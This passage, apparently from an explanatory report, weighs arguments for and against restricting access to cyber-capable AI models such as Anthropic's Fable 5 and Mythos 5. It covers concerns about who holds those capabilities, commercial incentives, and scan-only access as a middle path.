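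Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) sets out the letter's argument. Stamos said the government was alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept, which show that a flaw is real. Attackers can build on these, but defenders need them to understand what to fix. The letter said other models could also write them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that restrictions create "a massive imbalance" because only defenders have to obey them.

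This argument is strong for Fable 5 and weaker for Mythos 5. If attackers can already get an ability elsewhere, withholding it from defenders harms them and protects nobody. But Stamos himself said that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks, so in June, restricting that ability could still delay attackers. By September, GLM-5.3 had greatly weakened the case for restricting Mythos Preview, though it affected the case for restricting Mythos 5 less.

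Data Protection Report says Glasswing's restricted access is also likely to concentrate the benefits among organisations that already have the best security. Lindner warned about adding holders, but he also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller companies could struggle and that defenders who do not use AI have no chance of keeping up. The choice is difficult because he could be right on both points.

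Another objection is that Anthropic is effectively deciding who gets one of the most advanced cyber capabilities ever developed, as Fortune (2026) notes. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from models they consider too dangerous to release to everyone. This gives them a commercial reason to admit large customers, which are not necessarily the defenders most at risk.

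According to ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, OpenAI says it wants frontier models "in the hands of trusted defenders everywhere" before attackers use such abilities at scale. Its broad Daybreak Blue tier was a step toward that goal. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told ITPro that Blue filled the gap that had left Hugging Face's staff without frontier models during their incident. OpenAI later narrowed Blue users' access to its newest models.

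A developer can avoid part of the trade-off by giving people a model's results without letting them prompt it. Since August, Anthropic has let companies on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes. This helps many more defenders without giving each of them a login that a thief could use to write exploits. But a scan is of little use to a team investigating a live break-in, because the team has to ask the model its own questions.
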